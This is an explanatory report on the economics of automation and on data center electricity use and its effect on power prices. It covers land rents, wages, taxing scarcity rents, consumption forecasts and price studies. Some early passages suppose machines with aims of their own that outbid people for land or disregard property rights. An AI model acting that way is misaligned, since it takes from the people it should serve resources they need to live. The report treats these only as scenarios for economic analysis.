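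In an extension of the model that is closer to the dispute, the automated good needs a fixed stock of computers, and people want only a fixed amount of the good. As productivity rises, the same output needs fewer other inputs, and in Song's simulation the rent on the computers falls from 64 to almost nothing. In another version, computers put a hard limit on output and people want more than that limit allows, so the rent on computers rises from 446 to 607.

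The same algebra would apply to land as an input. If people had all the manufactured goods they wanted, industry would need less and less land to supply them, and land rents would fall. In Korinek's model, demand has no such limit because machines turn every surplus into more machines. Much of the difference between the two models therefore depends on whether demand for what machines produce has a limit. Human demand might have one, at least for some goods, but total demand might still be unlimited if investors keep reinvesting their profits or machines have aims of their own.

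### Would comparative advantage keep people employed?

The economics blogger Noah Smith used the idea of comparative advantage in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) to argue that people might keep good jobs even if machines did every job better. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if doing it means giving up less than others would. An investor who types faster than her secretary still does better to leave the typing to him and spend the time investing.

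In Smith's example, an AI doctor provides $1,000 worth of care in an hour and a human doctor provides $200 worth. But the computing power that runs the AI doctor could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in the same time. Using it for a medical appointment would give up $1,000 of value, so the patient sees the human doctor. Smith thinks this would hold even if AI became more plentiful, because a richer society would also find more valuable things for it to do.

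The argument needs a limit that applies to AI and not to people, such as computing power. Energy doesn't qualify, because people need it too. Smith wrote that if companies could turn more energy directly into more computing, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. He gave the example of horses, which were still best at pulling things after the car arrived. Most of them disappeared anyway, because cities had better uses for the land under the stables and the time spent looking after the animals.

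Smith thought this outcome was unlikely for people. Chip factories have become so expensive that their cost, rather than energy, might keep computing scarce, and he expected most governments to step in before anyone starved. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he still argued that jobs could be plentiful, but he opened with a warning that the real economic danger was AI taking the land and energy that people need. He called for laws to limit how much of both data centers can use.

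Even with such limits in place, the theory of comparative advantage does not predict how much a job will pay. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research group Epoch AI, points out that the theory shows only that both sides gain from trade, which is compatible with a wage too low to buy food. In the worked example, all 100 people still have jobs after the machines arrive, but at half the pay. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a forum essay, adds that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them.

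How far wages would fall depends on what else is scarce. In the model in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), wages end up equal to what the computing needed to replace a worker could earn elsewhere. Output in that model eventually rises in proportion to computing and labor, so a shortage of land doesn't lower wages. Barnett includes land and finds that wages fall when machine labor and capital grow together while the amount of land stays fixed. He argues that before industry, hunger limited how far wages could fall, because a starving workforce shrank until pay recovered. Machines would remove that limit because they could keep working for just the cost of their energy.

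Barnett thinks new technology could keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth must stop before then, but this is very weak evidence about the next century. Barnett's personal guess is that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The 20-year figure largely reflects the possibility that machine workers will multiply faster than factories and railroads, a shortage of capital that more building could relieve.

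### Would people's property protect them?

Barnett's forecast is about wages, and he is fairly optimistic about living standards. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that most people will probably be much better off after full automation because they will also have income from investments. The three have a commercial interest in this conclusion, since their company works on automating labor.

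A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar case in reply to *Gradual Disempowerment*. Retired people live comfortably on savings, investments and pensions without working. They could not defend these assets by force against the rest of society, but they don't need to because the law protects them. People in an automated economy could likewise trade land or shares for whatever they wanted.

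The worked example supports this for anyone who owns enough. Owning one unit of land turns a 50% loss into a 25% gain, and with 9,900 machines it makes the owner five times as rich as she was at the start. But ownership is very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, Growiec and colleagues report 0.42 for income before redistribution in the United States, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies.

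Song gives a formula for how this affects access to land. Once people have bought the automated goods they want, each person's share of the fixed good is a weighted average of her share of the remaining purchasing power and the share of the land she owns. Someone with no remaining purchasing power and no land gets none of the fixed good, while someone with average purchasing power and no land gets half the average amount if the weights are equal.

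Owners also have to be able to keep their property. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* answered the property argument with a parable about monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city, where all the important business happens. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who honestly defend their interests, but these representatives cannot participate fully in the city's growth and gradually become a small, weak constituency. Companies keep bidding for the forest and the government keeps taxing it. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and they then go broke paying rent.

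The parable doesn't explain how a monkey that owns its patch of forest would lose it. The monkey pays no rent, however high the market price goes, and can lose the patch only by selling it, failing to pay a tax that rises with the price, or having it taken.

People may well sell their land to machines. Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons: people could be less patient than machines, and machines could outbid other people because they can earn more from the land. A seller gets a good price and is rich for a while, but afterwards she depends on her investments keeping up with land prices. Another forum commenter doubted that people's capital would earn as much as capital managed by AI. If her fund grows by 8% a year and land prices rise by 10%, after 50 years the fund is 47 times as large but buys 60% less land.

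As a remedy, Korinek and Stiglitz propose barring people from selling their share of land to machines, which would create what they call a human "reservation". Because energy is used up when consumed, they propose giving people permanent rights to a flow of it, or an income that rises with the price of scarce resources. They add in a footnote that all of this assumes the machines respect property rights.

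That assumption matters more when nobody can earn a living, because people can't then work to replace stolen savings. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, an essay on a revolution that hurt property owners, lists an easily defended stake as one of three things that let ordinary people benefit from investing. One skeptic on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept people out of their habitat.

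People can also lose out in less violent ways. In his interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud mentioned the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Their decline was only relative, so the example is a fairly mild warning about property. It is a bigger problem for Observation 3, because landowners should have been the great winners from industrial growth, yet much of the gain went to other people. Two centuries of machinery have not yet made land the main limit on production, and Trammell and Patel describe natural resources' share of income as historically rather flat.

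### Taxing scarcity rent, or limiting the machines

If landowners took most of the gains, land would be an unusually good tax base. It cannot move abroad, and Growiec and colleagues note that taxing it would do little to distort the economy. Electricity is also fairly easy to tax, because utilities already meter it. Land is harder to assess, because its value is difficult to separate from the value of whatever stands on it.

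At present the tax would raise far too little, since even taking all the income from natural resources would bring in less than a tenth of what Americans earn from work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, also expect limited revenue today, but think that taxes on land, radio spectrum and other fixed factors will become more valuable as income from work shrinks. If wages fall because land is scarce, rents rise at the same time, as in the worked example, so the tax raises more money when workers need it.

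The insurance fails if the gains go to owners of something other than land. In Growiec and colleagues' own model, which leaves out land and energy, computers and robots are the bottleneck, and their owners eventually receive almost all income. A land tax would miss most of that income. Growiec and colleagues favor taxing capital or giving everyone a share of it.

A land tax could also force sales like those in the monkey parable. Someone who lives on her own plot and has little income may be unable to pay a tax based on what a data center would offer for the land. If the government divides the revenue equally among everyone, a person with an average amount of land gets back what she paid, but if it spends the money on something else, she may have to sell.

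A tax on what people buy would not reach machines that use resources for their own growth. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such machines to harvesting a growing stock, where people have to decide how much to take now and how much to leave to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax on the machines' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%.

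Another proposal, by Larsen and colleagues, is for countries to cap the total production of robots and computing power, sell tradable permits to the highest bidders and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues, who discuss the plan, treat it as a tax on capital combined with a basic income. Where land is scarce, a cap would also limit how far machines reduce the amount of land that a wage can rent, whereas a tax on land rent changes only who receives the rent. In the worked example, a cap of 300 machine workers would keep that amount from falling below a quarter of a unit, but society would forgo whatever additional machines would have produced.

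## How much electricity data centers use

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an April 2026 overview from the International Energy Agency (IEA). That was about 1.7% of the world's electricity use that year, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* gives as 28,600 terawatt-hours. The data center figure covers all their computing, from bank records and video streaming to AI.

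The 485 figure is an estimate rather than a metered total. Few operators report how much electricity they use, so analysts mostly calculate it from the number of machines that manufacturers have sold.

### From shipments to terawatt-hours

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government-funded research center, has documented its method in detail. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) start with sales figures from market research firms and then take four steps.

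1. Count the servers (data center computers) now running, by adding up past shipments and subtracting the machines that have reached the end of their working lives.
2. Estimate the average power of each type of server, which depends on how hard it works:

   average power = utilization × busy power + (1 − utilization) × idle power

3. Multiply by the number of servers and by the 8,760 hours in a year, and add the storage and networking equipment.
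4. Multiply by an overhead for cooling and for losses in the building's wiring. Engineers call this ratio power usage effectiveness.

Suppose operators buy 200,000 AI servers a year and run each one for five years, so that a million are in service. Each server is busy 20% of the time, drawing 7.5 kilowatts when busy and 2 kilowatts when idle. Its average power is then 0.2 × 7.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.1 kilowatts. A million servers draw 3.1 gigawatts and use 27 terawatt-hours a year. An overhead of 14% brings the total to 31 terawatt-hours.

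The 20% utilization figure is low because most AI servers answer requests from users, a job known as inference, and operators need enough servers for the busiest hour of the day. Smith and colleagues put the utilization of servers that train new models at 80%, which would double the average power in the example to 6.4 kilowatts.

Now suppose that the inference servers are 30% busy and draw 3 kilowatts when idle. The same million machines would use 43 terawatt-hours, or 40% more, with no change in the sales figures.

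### Which assumptions matter most

Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Their central forecast for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8%. They also varied their assumptions, first one at a time and then all in the same direction.

| Assumption | US data centers in 2030 (terawatt-hours) | Share of US electricity |
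|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 649 | 11.8% |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 | 10.5% |
| 15% more AI chips of the custom kind that companies such as Google design for themselves | 664 | 12.1% |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 | 10.7% |
| Inference servers are busier, and AI servers draw more power when idle | 782 | 14.2% |
| Everything low | 521 | 9.5% |
| Everything high | 843 | 15.3% |

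The estimate changes most with assumptions about how AI servers behave in daily use, which outsiders know least about. Measurements at another national laboratory found that idle servers draw 20% of their maximum power. Some industry experts told Smith and colleagues that the figure could be 50% in commercial AI data centers, where operators may keep idle machines partly active so that they respond faster. A hardware designer at a large chip company supported the 20% figure but could not confirm that it holds once customers change the settings. The high scenarios assume 30%, so electricity use could exceed 843 terawatt-hours.

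The number of chips is also uncertain, because market researchers can rely on firm orders for only the next six months to two years and are guessing beyond that. In recent releases, one firm cut its forecast of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised its forecast of buyers' spending. It made both changes because the industry is moving to fewer, larger chips that each need more power. A lower forecast for chip shipments therefore doesn't necessarily mean lower electricity use.

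Some of Smith and colleagues' choices probably make their central forecast too high. Lacking better data, they count all custom AI chips sold worldwide as running in the United States, although Google runs some of its own in the Netherlands and Taiwan. They also don't model a shortage of grid power, so their forecast is closer to what the machines would use if the grid could power all of them.

### The world total

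The IEA's forecast for data centers' electricity use in 2030 has risen slightly. In April 2025 it was 945 terawatt-hours, slightly more than Japan's total electricity consumption (The Star, *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030*, 2025). A year later it was 950. *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Davies, 2026) gives a figure of about 1,000 from the agency's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, under the Stated Policies Scenario, which follows the policies governments have already set out.

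A thousand terawatt-hours would be about 3% of the world's electricity use in 2030, if the total reaches 33,600 terawatt-hours, the figure given in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centers would account for roughly a tenth of the growth in world electricity use between 2025 and 2030. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers will account for a third of the growth in the United States from 2024 to 2030.

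The American and world forecasts don't fit together well. If the United States uses 649 terawatt-hours in 2030 and the world uses 1,000, about 350 are left for the rest of the world, compared with about 220 in 2024. American use would have to more than triple over that period while use elsewhere grew by less than 60%. That could happen, but more likely the two organizations disagree about future American use. In 2025 the IEA expected American data centers to use only about 430 terawatt-hours in 2030, a third less than Smith and colleagues now forecast. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about how many servers and chips companies will buy.

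Estimates differ even for recent years. *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026), a story by the Indian news agency IANS, gives an estimate of 447 terawatt-hours for 2025. The IEA's figure is 38 terawatt-hours higher, a difference of more than half the growth the IEA found for that year.

### Homes, cars and air conditioners

A data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses about as much electricity as 88,000 homes, 290,000 electric cars or 880,000 room air conditioners. This assumes that a home uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, an electric car 3,000 and a room air conditioner 1,000. These are rough figures, and all three vary a great deal with climate and habits.

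The demand is also concentrated in a small space. The IEA expects that by 2027 a rack of AI servers the size of a large refrigerator could have the same peak demand as 65 households.

Data centers' electricity use rose by about 70 terawatt-hours in 2025, less than a tenth of the worldwide increase of roughly 830 terawatt-hours. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* lists data centers, electric vehicles, air conditioners and heat pumps as sources of growth up to 2030. Buildings, a category in which the agency includes data centers, accounted for nearly 45% of the increase in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

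Data centers account for less than half of the growth in the world's electricity demand. But their use grew by 17% that year while total use grew by 3%, and if that gap lasted long enough, their small share of the total would become large.

### How much of it is AI

In 2024 the United States had about 31 million servers running, including 4.2 million that Smith and colleagues count as AI servers with specialized chips. They expect AI servers to make up nearly 40% of all servers by 2030 and use 84% of server electricity. That would be 55% of all the electricity data centers use. Adding the cooling for those servers, at the rate the laboratory applies to AI facilities, brings AI's share to about 62%.

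The rest would go to ordinary computing, which is also growing. A company that moves its payroll to the cloud adds to data center demand without using AI, so AI would account for only part of the 11.8%.

The IEA instead divides electricity use by type of data center. It estimates that use at data centers focused on AI rose by 50% in 2025 and will triple between 2025 and 2030, while use at all data centers doubles. It also found from satellite images that the capacity of the most advanced AI sites more than tripled in 18 months.

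Most of AI's electricity goes to running models rather than training them. Smith and colleagues assume that training took about 35% of AI servers' electricity in 2024 and will take 20% in 2030. Demand therefore depends largely on how much people and companies use AI.

### More efficient machines, heavier use

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. AI now usually uses less electricity to answer a simple text question than a television uses in the same time. If AI answered every conventional internet search in the world this way, it would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centers use now.

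People now use AI for tasks that take more energy. Making a video, or having an AI agent work through a long job, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a text answer. Suppose a user asked one question a day last year and now gives an agent one job a day, which would take 1,000 times as much energy at the same efficiency. Even if efficiency has improved tenfold, she uses 100 times as much electricity as before.

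Large AI companies reported three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times the revenue. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI data centers used 50% more electricity, they completed about 15 times as many tasks of the same difficulty. This estimate is rough because some of the electricity went into training.

Efficiency gains still matter. Without them, the same work would have taken far more electricity or, more likely, nobody would have paid for most of it. But they also make computing cheaper, which is partly why people use more of it, so a forecaster can't simply subtract the efficiency gain from next year's total.

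### Requests for grid connections

Adding up the power developers have requested gives much larger numbers. In Britain, 140 proposed data centers could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand, according to *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, an article from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET).

The real demand is likely to be lower, for several reasons. A developer can apply in several places for one building and keep whichever connection comes first, so the building may appear in the total more than once. Some developers never find the money or the customers for their projects. Those who do build often ask for a bigger connection than they need at first, then fill the building with servers over several years.

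Even a finished data center leaves much of its connection unused, because operators want spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance. Smith and colleagues assume that American data centers use about 50% of their connection on average. Their figure of 649 terawatt-hours for 2030 equals an average draw of 74 gigawatts, which would require 148 gigawatts of connections. At the same 50% rate, the 50 gigawatts in Britain would mean an average draw of 25 gigawatts if every project went ahead. A grid operator still has to take the larger number into account, since a customer with a 100-megawatt connection may use all of it.

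Slow grid connections and shortages of equipment and memory chips also hold demand down. The IEA thinks these bottlenecks have made the fastest growth before 2030 less likely, even though companies are spending more than ever. Some American developers plan to generate power from gas on site, but only about a fifth of those projects had begun clearing land or building. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the November outlook also warns of considerable strain on existing grids.

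A forecast that is low because new supply arrives slowly is not reassuring for other customers. When supply can't grow, more electricity for one user means less for another. Virginia, which has a great many data centers, could face a large gap between demand and supply. Marciniak describes a study for the state legislature which found that electricity demand there could double within ten years if nothing held it back, mainly because of data centers. Building enough power plants and lines for even half of that growth would be difficult.

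### How earlier forecasts turned out

Berkeley Lab's previous report, the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* from December 2024, estimated that American data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 and forecast that they would use 325 to 580 in 2028 (Smith, 2025). The new central forecast for 2028 is 464, close to the middle of the old range, but the estimate for 2024 is at the low end of what the laboratory had expected. The new report also implies that use in 2023 was about 168 terawatt-hours instead of 176. Companies had bought fewer AI chips than the first sales figures indicated, and experts had persuaded the laboratory that inference servers, for which it had assumed a utilization of 40%, were idle more of the time.

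The IEA did well over a shorter period. Growth of 17% in 2025 was in line with what it had projected.

Comparing the forecasts with later estimates is a weaker check than it looks, because both come from much the same models. A mistake about idle power would be in both, so the comparison would not reveal it. The comparison mainly tests whether analysts correctly predicted how many machines companies would buy.

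The forecasts for 2030 also assume different growth rates. The IEA's world total requires growth of about 14% to 16% a year, a little slower than in 2025. Berkeley Lab's central forecast has American growth rising from 14% in 2024 to 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, then averaging about 21% a year until 2030. If growth stayed at 14%, American data centers would use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030, close to the IEA's older figure for the country. In her talk, Smith said that forecasts for three or four years ahead can draw on chip orders and buildings under construction, but that longer ones are much more speculative.

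### Local shares, and who goes without

Data centers used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. Marciniak cites projections from the Irish regulator that the share could reach 31% by 2034, counting only demand that operators have already contracted for. The world average of 1.7% is little use to an Irish grid planner, who has to meet peak demand at the particular substations where data centers connect.

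Data centers' 22% share of a country's electricity also doesn't show whether anyone else has less, because that depends on whether power companies built enough new plants and lines for them. These totals count only electricity that somebody used, so they leave out the West London housing projects that were waiting for a grid connection. If a family turns off its air conditioner because the price has gone up, the totals show only slightly lower household demand, just as they would if the family had bought a more efficient one.

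## Statistical studies of data centers and electricity prices

A new data center can raise its neighbors' electricity bills or lower them. Bills go up if supplying it requires more expensive power plants, and down if it helps pay for power lines that the neighbors would otherwise pay for alone. Both effects often occur at once. Researchers who have tried to measure the net effect have found increases, decreases and no clear change.

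### How one customer changes everyone's price

In much of the United States, power plants sell electricity in a wholesale market. The grid operator runs the cheapest plants first and adds more expensive ones until supply meets demand. The last plant added sets the price that every running plant receives.

*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) estimates that the average running costs of American power plants in 2025 were $31 per megawatt-hour for coal, $47 for gas and $356 for oil. Suppose a region has 600 megawatts of coal plants, 500 megawatts of gas plants and some oil-fired plants, all with these running costs. On a mild evening people use 700 megawatts, so gas plants set the price at $47. Adding a 150-megawatt data center doesn't change that price, because the gas plants can supply it too.

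On a hot afternoon people use 1,000 megawatts, and the data center brings the total to 1,150. That is 50 more than the coal and gas plants can produce, so an oil plant starts up, and the price of all the electricity sold that hour rises to $356 per megawatt-hour. Generating the data center's power costs about $22,500, but buyers together pay $362,000 more than before. Most of the difference goes to coal and gas plants whose running costs have not risen. Economists call this a transfer, because it moves money from customers to plant owners without using any extra fuel.

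Retail prices also have to cover fixed costs, such as power lines and substations, which depend little on how much electricity people use. For example, a utility with $100 million a year in fixed costs that sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data center buys another 0.25 billion kilowatt-hours a year and serving it adds $15 million to the utility's annual costs, the charge falls to 9.2 cents for everyone. If serving it adds $40 million, the charge rises to 11.2 cents. The charge stays at 10 cents if the added cost is $25 million, which is 10 cents for each new kilowatt-hour.

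Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, apply the same test to the whole power system. Average prices fall if the combined cost of running plants and keeping enough capacity for the new demand is lower than the current average cost. They expect this was true nearly everywhere in the United States in recent years, because many lines had room to carry more power and new plants tended to be cheaper than the mix customers were already paying for.

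Customers see the saving only if regulators pass it on. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, criticizes some utilities for calculating their rates from new costs and old sales. In the example, dividing the new $115 million by the old 1 billion kilowatt-hours gives 11.5 cents, although 9.2 cents would cover the costs. Martin and Peskoe (2025), in *Extracting Profits from the Public*, argue that a utility can also offer a data center a discount and recover the money from everyone else. Utilities have a reason to do this because they compete for data centers.

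### Why comparing states is not enough

In a simple comparison of states, electricity prices did not rise most where demand grew most. In a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle, demand in North Dakota grew by almost 40%, partly because of data centers, while the price fell by about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour after inflation. In Virginia, demand grew by 14% and the price fell by 1 cent, according to a press account quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are new data centers boosting electricity prices?* (2025). *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, found the same pattern. States where demand shrank had the largest price increases.

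This pattern could arise because growth spreads fixed costs, but it has other explanations. Developers prefer states with cheap power, so low prices may attract data centers rather than result from them. High prices also make people and factories use less electricity. California's average price rose by nearly 40% between 2021 and 2024, largely because of wildfire costs, and would have done so with or without data centers. To isolate the effect of data centers, a researcher has to estimate what prices would have been without them.

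### Simulating the wholesale market

Kay, Reaser and Taylor do this with a computer model of the wholesale market. Two of the three work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. They estimate each fuel-burning plant's running cost for every hour:

running cost = fuel burned per megawatt-hour × fuel price + maintenance + pollution permits.

The model then calculates the cheapest combination of plants that meets demand, once with data centers and once without. The difference between the two resulting electricity prices is the estimated effect of the data centers.

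Kay and colleagues estimate in a revision from October 2026 that data centers had raised wholesale electricity prices by 6.9% nationally and by 15.0% in northern Virginia by 2025. In their preferred scenario, the national figure reaches 12.3% by 2028. Roughly half of the extra money paid to generators is a transfer to plants that would have run anyway. Regions with few data centers also pay more, because their plants sell power to regions with many.

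In their first draft, from March 2026, Kay and colleagues estimated the increase so far at 2 to 6%, and projected 20% by 2028 if construction was moderate and 50% if both construction and machine use were heavy. The revision adds trade among 23 regional markets over lines of limited capacity. Its estimate for the past is higher and its main forecast is lower, so both should be treated as approximate. The model also depends on guesses about the data centers, because about a third of them did not report their power capacity and none reported how much of it they used.

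Another limitation is that the simulation removes the data centers but keeps the same power plants. Without data centers, companies would probably have built fewer plants and closed more old ones, so prices would not have been as low as the simulation shows. The method is good at measuring data centers' effect on prices before supply has had time to adjust, but it tends to overstate the effect over longer periods.

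Wholesale power is part of a household's bill. The average American home paid 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026), so a home that used 1,000 kilowatt-hours in a month paid about $183. If wholesale power made up 5 of those 18 cents, a 6.9% increase in its price would account for about $3.20 of the monthly bill, and northern Virginia's 15% increase for about $6.50. Savings on fixed costs would reduce these amounts, and the cost of new power lines would increase them.

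### What customers paid

Studies of retail prices measure the combined effect of both mechanisms. *Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's energy policy center, linked the arrival of data centers between 2010 and 2024 to the prices, investments and regulatory decisions of the utilities that served them. It found that data centers raised average retail prices by 2.7% and residential prices by 2.1%. A 2.1% increase adds about $3.85 to a monthly bill of $183.

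The increase was 5.6% at investor-owned utilities and smaller at publicly owned ones. There was no increase at cooperatives, which belong to their customers. If homes served by investor-owned utilities saw the full 5.6% increase, they paid about $10 more a month.

Regulators let investor-owned utilities earn a return on the value of their equipment, known as the rate base, so these companies gain from building more. Meeks and colleagues found that utilities' investment and rate bases both grew after data centers arrived. Prices rose less where utilities made fuller use of their existing equipment, which is consistent with the fixed-cost example. Prices rose more in states that have opened power generation to competition, where customers' bills generally reflect wholesale prices more directly.

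Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, studied 385 data centers and the 42 utilities serving them. Their results appear in Nordqvist (2026), *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. Data centers added between 2020 and 2025 raised industrial prices by $5.40 per megawatt-hour and residential prices by $1.70, which adds $1.70 to the monthly bill of a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The researchers attribute 15% of the industrial price increase over the period and 4% of the residential increase to data centers.

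Rana and Netessine's *Watts Behind the AI Revolution*, an earlier description of the project, names two methods. Difference-in-differences compares price changes at utilities that gained data centers with price changes at utilities that did not. Synthetic control combines several unaffected utilities into an artificial one whose prices closely match those of the utility under study before its data center opened. The gap between the real and artificial utilities' prices after the opening is the estimated effect.

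The increases came from colocation centers, which rent space to many businesses. The researchers found no discernible increase for sites associated with the major technology companies. Homes were also less affected where the utility had experience with large industrial customers. Netessine was an Amazon Scholar until April 2026, and Harvard reports that the team received no research funding from the companies discussed. In a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026), Netessine blames most of the recent rise in prices on gas, an aging grid, and storm and wildfire damage.

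### Why 4% is less than 2.1%

News stories often put these numbers side by side, although they are percentages of different things. Meeks and colleagues' 2.1% is a share of the price. Rana, Kaps and Netessine's 4% is a share of the increase in the price. If $1.70 is 4% of the increase, then residential prices at those utilities rose by about

$1.70 / 0.04 = $42.50 per megawatt-hour,

or 4.25 cents per kilowatt-hour. Compared with the full national price of 18.31 cents, the data centers' 0.17 cents is only 0.9%. The study with the larger percentage therefore found less than half as large an effect on bills.

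The Dallas figure of 6.9% is a share of the wholesale price, which is only part of the retail price. Under the 5-cent assumption above, it amounts to 1.8% of the bill, close to Meeks and colleagues' 2.1%. The match is partly luck, since the two estimates cover different years and only the retail estimate includes the cost of power lines.

The studies also cover different periods. Meeks and colleagues' data begin in 2010, when data centers were smaller and demand for electricity was hardly growing. Rana, Kaps and Netessine cover 2020 to 2025, which includes the start of the AI boom and a surge in fuel prices and inflation. A large price increase from other causes makes the share due to data centers look small.

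Comparisons between utilities could also understate how much data centers have added to bills across the country. If data centers in Virginia make wholesale power more expensive in Kentucky, customers in both states pay more, but the comparison measures only the difference between the two increases. Kay and colleagues' finding that trade spreads price increases suggests that this matters.

### Other estimates, from up 13% to down 3.5%

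A University of Southern California study by Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt examined the effect of data centers on wholesale and retail electricity prices. In the year after a data center started up, wholesale prices in its zone, an area covering hundreds of grid connection points, were $3.44 per megawatt-hour higher. Less of the increase appeared in retail prices, where doubling a utility's data center capacity was associated with a 0.62% rise in residential prices, or about $1 a month. NCEA's *Rising Electricity Rates*, an issue brief that Hiatt co-wrote, uses this to argue that data centers are not to blame for higher bills. It also acknowledges that the retail figure is an association and may not be causal, and that most grids still had comfortable reserves during the period.

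Ryu and Hiatt found the increase mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities, and no significant effect at investor-owned ones. Meeks and colleagues found the opposite. The brief suggests that small utilities are less able to protect themselves against swings in wholesale prices, which is as plausible as the explanation based on rate bases. Until someone explains why the two datasets give different results, it would be unwise to conclude that any type of ownership protects customers.

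*Large-Load Electricity Customers and Spillovers on Household Prices* (Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci, 2026) found much larger effects for the years since the AI boom began. Ten more data centers raised electricity prices by 13%, and a single very large one raised them by 4%. The effect was larger for households than for businesses, the reverse of what Rana, Kaps and Netessine found. The researchers used the location of fiber-optic cables laid before the boom to predict where data centers would go. This avoids the bias from developers choosing places with cheap power, as long as prices in places with good cables were not rising for some other reason, such as suburban growth.

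Watten and colleagues used a similar idea and found that data centers lowered prices. Long-distance cables usually run beside interstate highways, so states that were assigned more miles of highway in a 1947 plan tend to attract more data centers today. The 1947 planners could not have known what electricity would cost in 2024, so the study uses their plan to predict data center growth and estimates how prices changed with that predicted growth. Watten and Blanford work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which gets much of its funding from utilities.

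Watten and colleagues report that doubling data center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by 3.5% between 2015 and 2024, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4% to 12.1%. They report a fall half as large for 2019 to 2024. These figures are slightly too high for a doubling. The estimate for 2015 to 2024 is an elasticity of −0.035, so doubling capacity multiplies the price by 2^(−0.035), a fall of 2.4%.

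The result also depends heavily on the highway map. Because the map never changes, the researchers could not use it and also control for every lasting difference between states. They controlled for region, population and economic output, but a state with long highways may have cheap power for other reasons, such as geography. When they drop the map and control for all lasting differences between states, the estimated effect is close to zero. It is exactly zero when they look only at year-to-year changes, which they take as a sign that savings arrive slowly. The map is also a fairly weak predictor of where data centers were built over the full period, although the researchers used a test designed for weak predictors.

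Watten and colleagues also looked for signs that households were subsidizing businesses. When business demand within a state rose by 10%, households paid about 1% less for the same amount of electricity. That is evidence against widespread subsidies, but a state average can't rule out a costly deal between one utility and one data center.

The studies by Scalera and colleagues and by Watten and colleagues both rely on fiber-optic cables but reach opposite conclusions. They could both be right if a data center raises prices at the utility that serves it while power is scarce, and the rest of the state benefits later because power lines are better used. This explanation is a guess that neither study tests.

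The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026), at Rutgers University, studied household electricity bills. When it grouped bills by utility, the level at which regulators set rates, one estimate was an increase of $0.35 a month and another was a decrease of $2.00 a month. Neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The table converts each residential result into a change in the monthly bill of a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. For results given as percentages, the conversion uses July 2026 prices. A home that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would see changes about a sixth smaller. The New Jersey figures are for actual bills.

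| Study | Result | Change in monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Meeks and colleagues | 2.1% after data centers arrive | +$3.85 |
| Rana, Kaps and Netessine, reported by Nordqvist | $1.70 per megawatt-hour | +$1.70 |
| Ryu and Hiatt, reported by NCEA | 0.62% if a utility's data center capacity doubles | about +$1 |
| Scalera and colleagues | 4% for one very large data center (all customers) | about +$7 |
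| Watten and colleagues | −3.5% as published, −2.4% as recalculated, if a state's capacity doubles | −$6.40 or −$4.40 |
| New Jersey State Policy Lab | no significant effect | +$0.35 or −$2.00 |

The rows measure different events, so their average would be meaningless. Most of the estimated increases are a few dollars a month. At the utilities Rana, Kaps and Netessine studied, the residential price of the same amount of electricity rose by about $42.50, so their evidence suggests that most of the recent increase has causes other than data centers.

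### The capacity auctions in PJM

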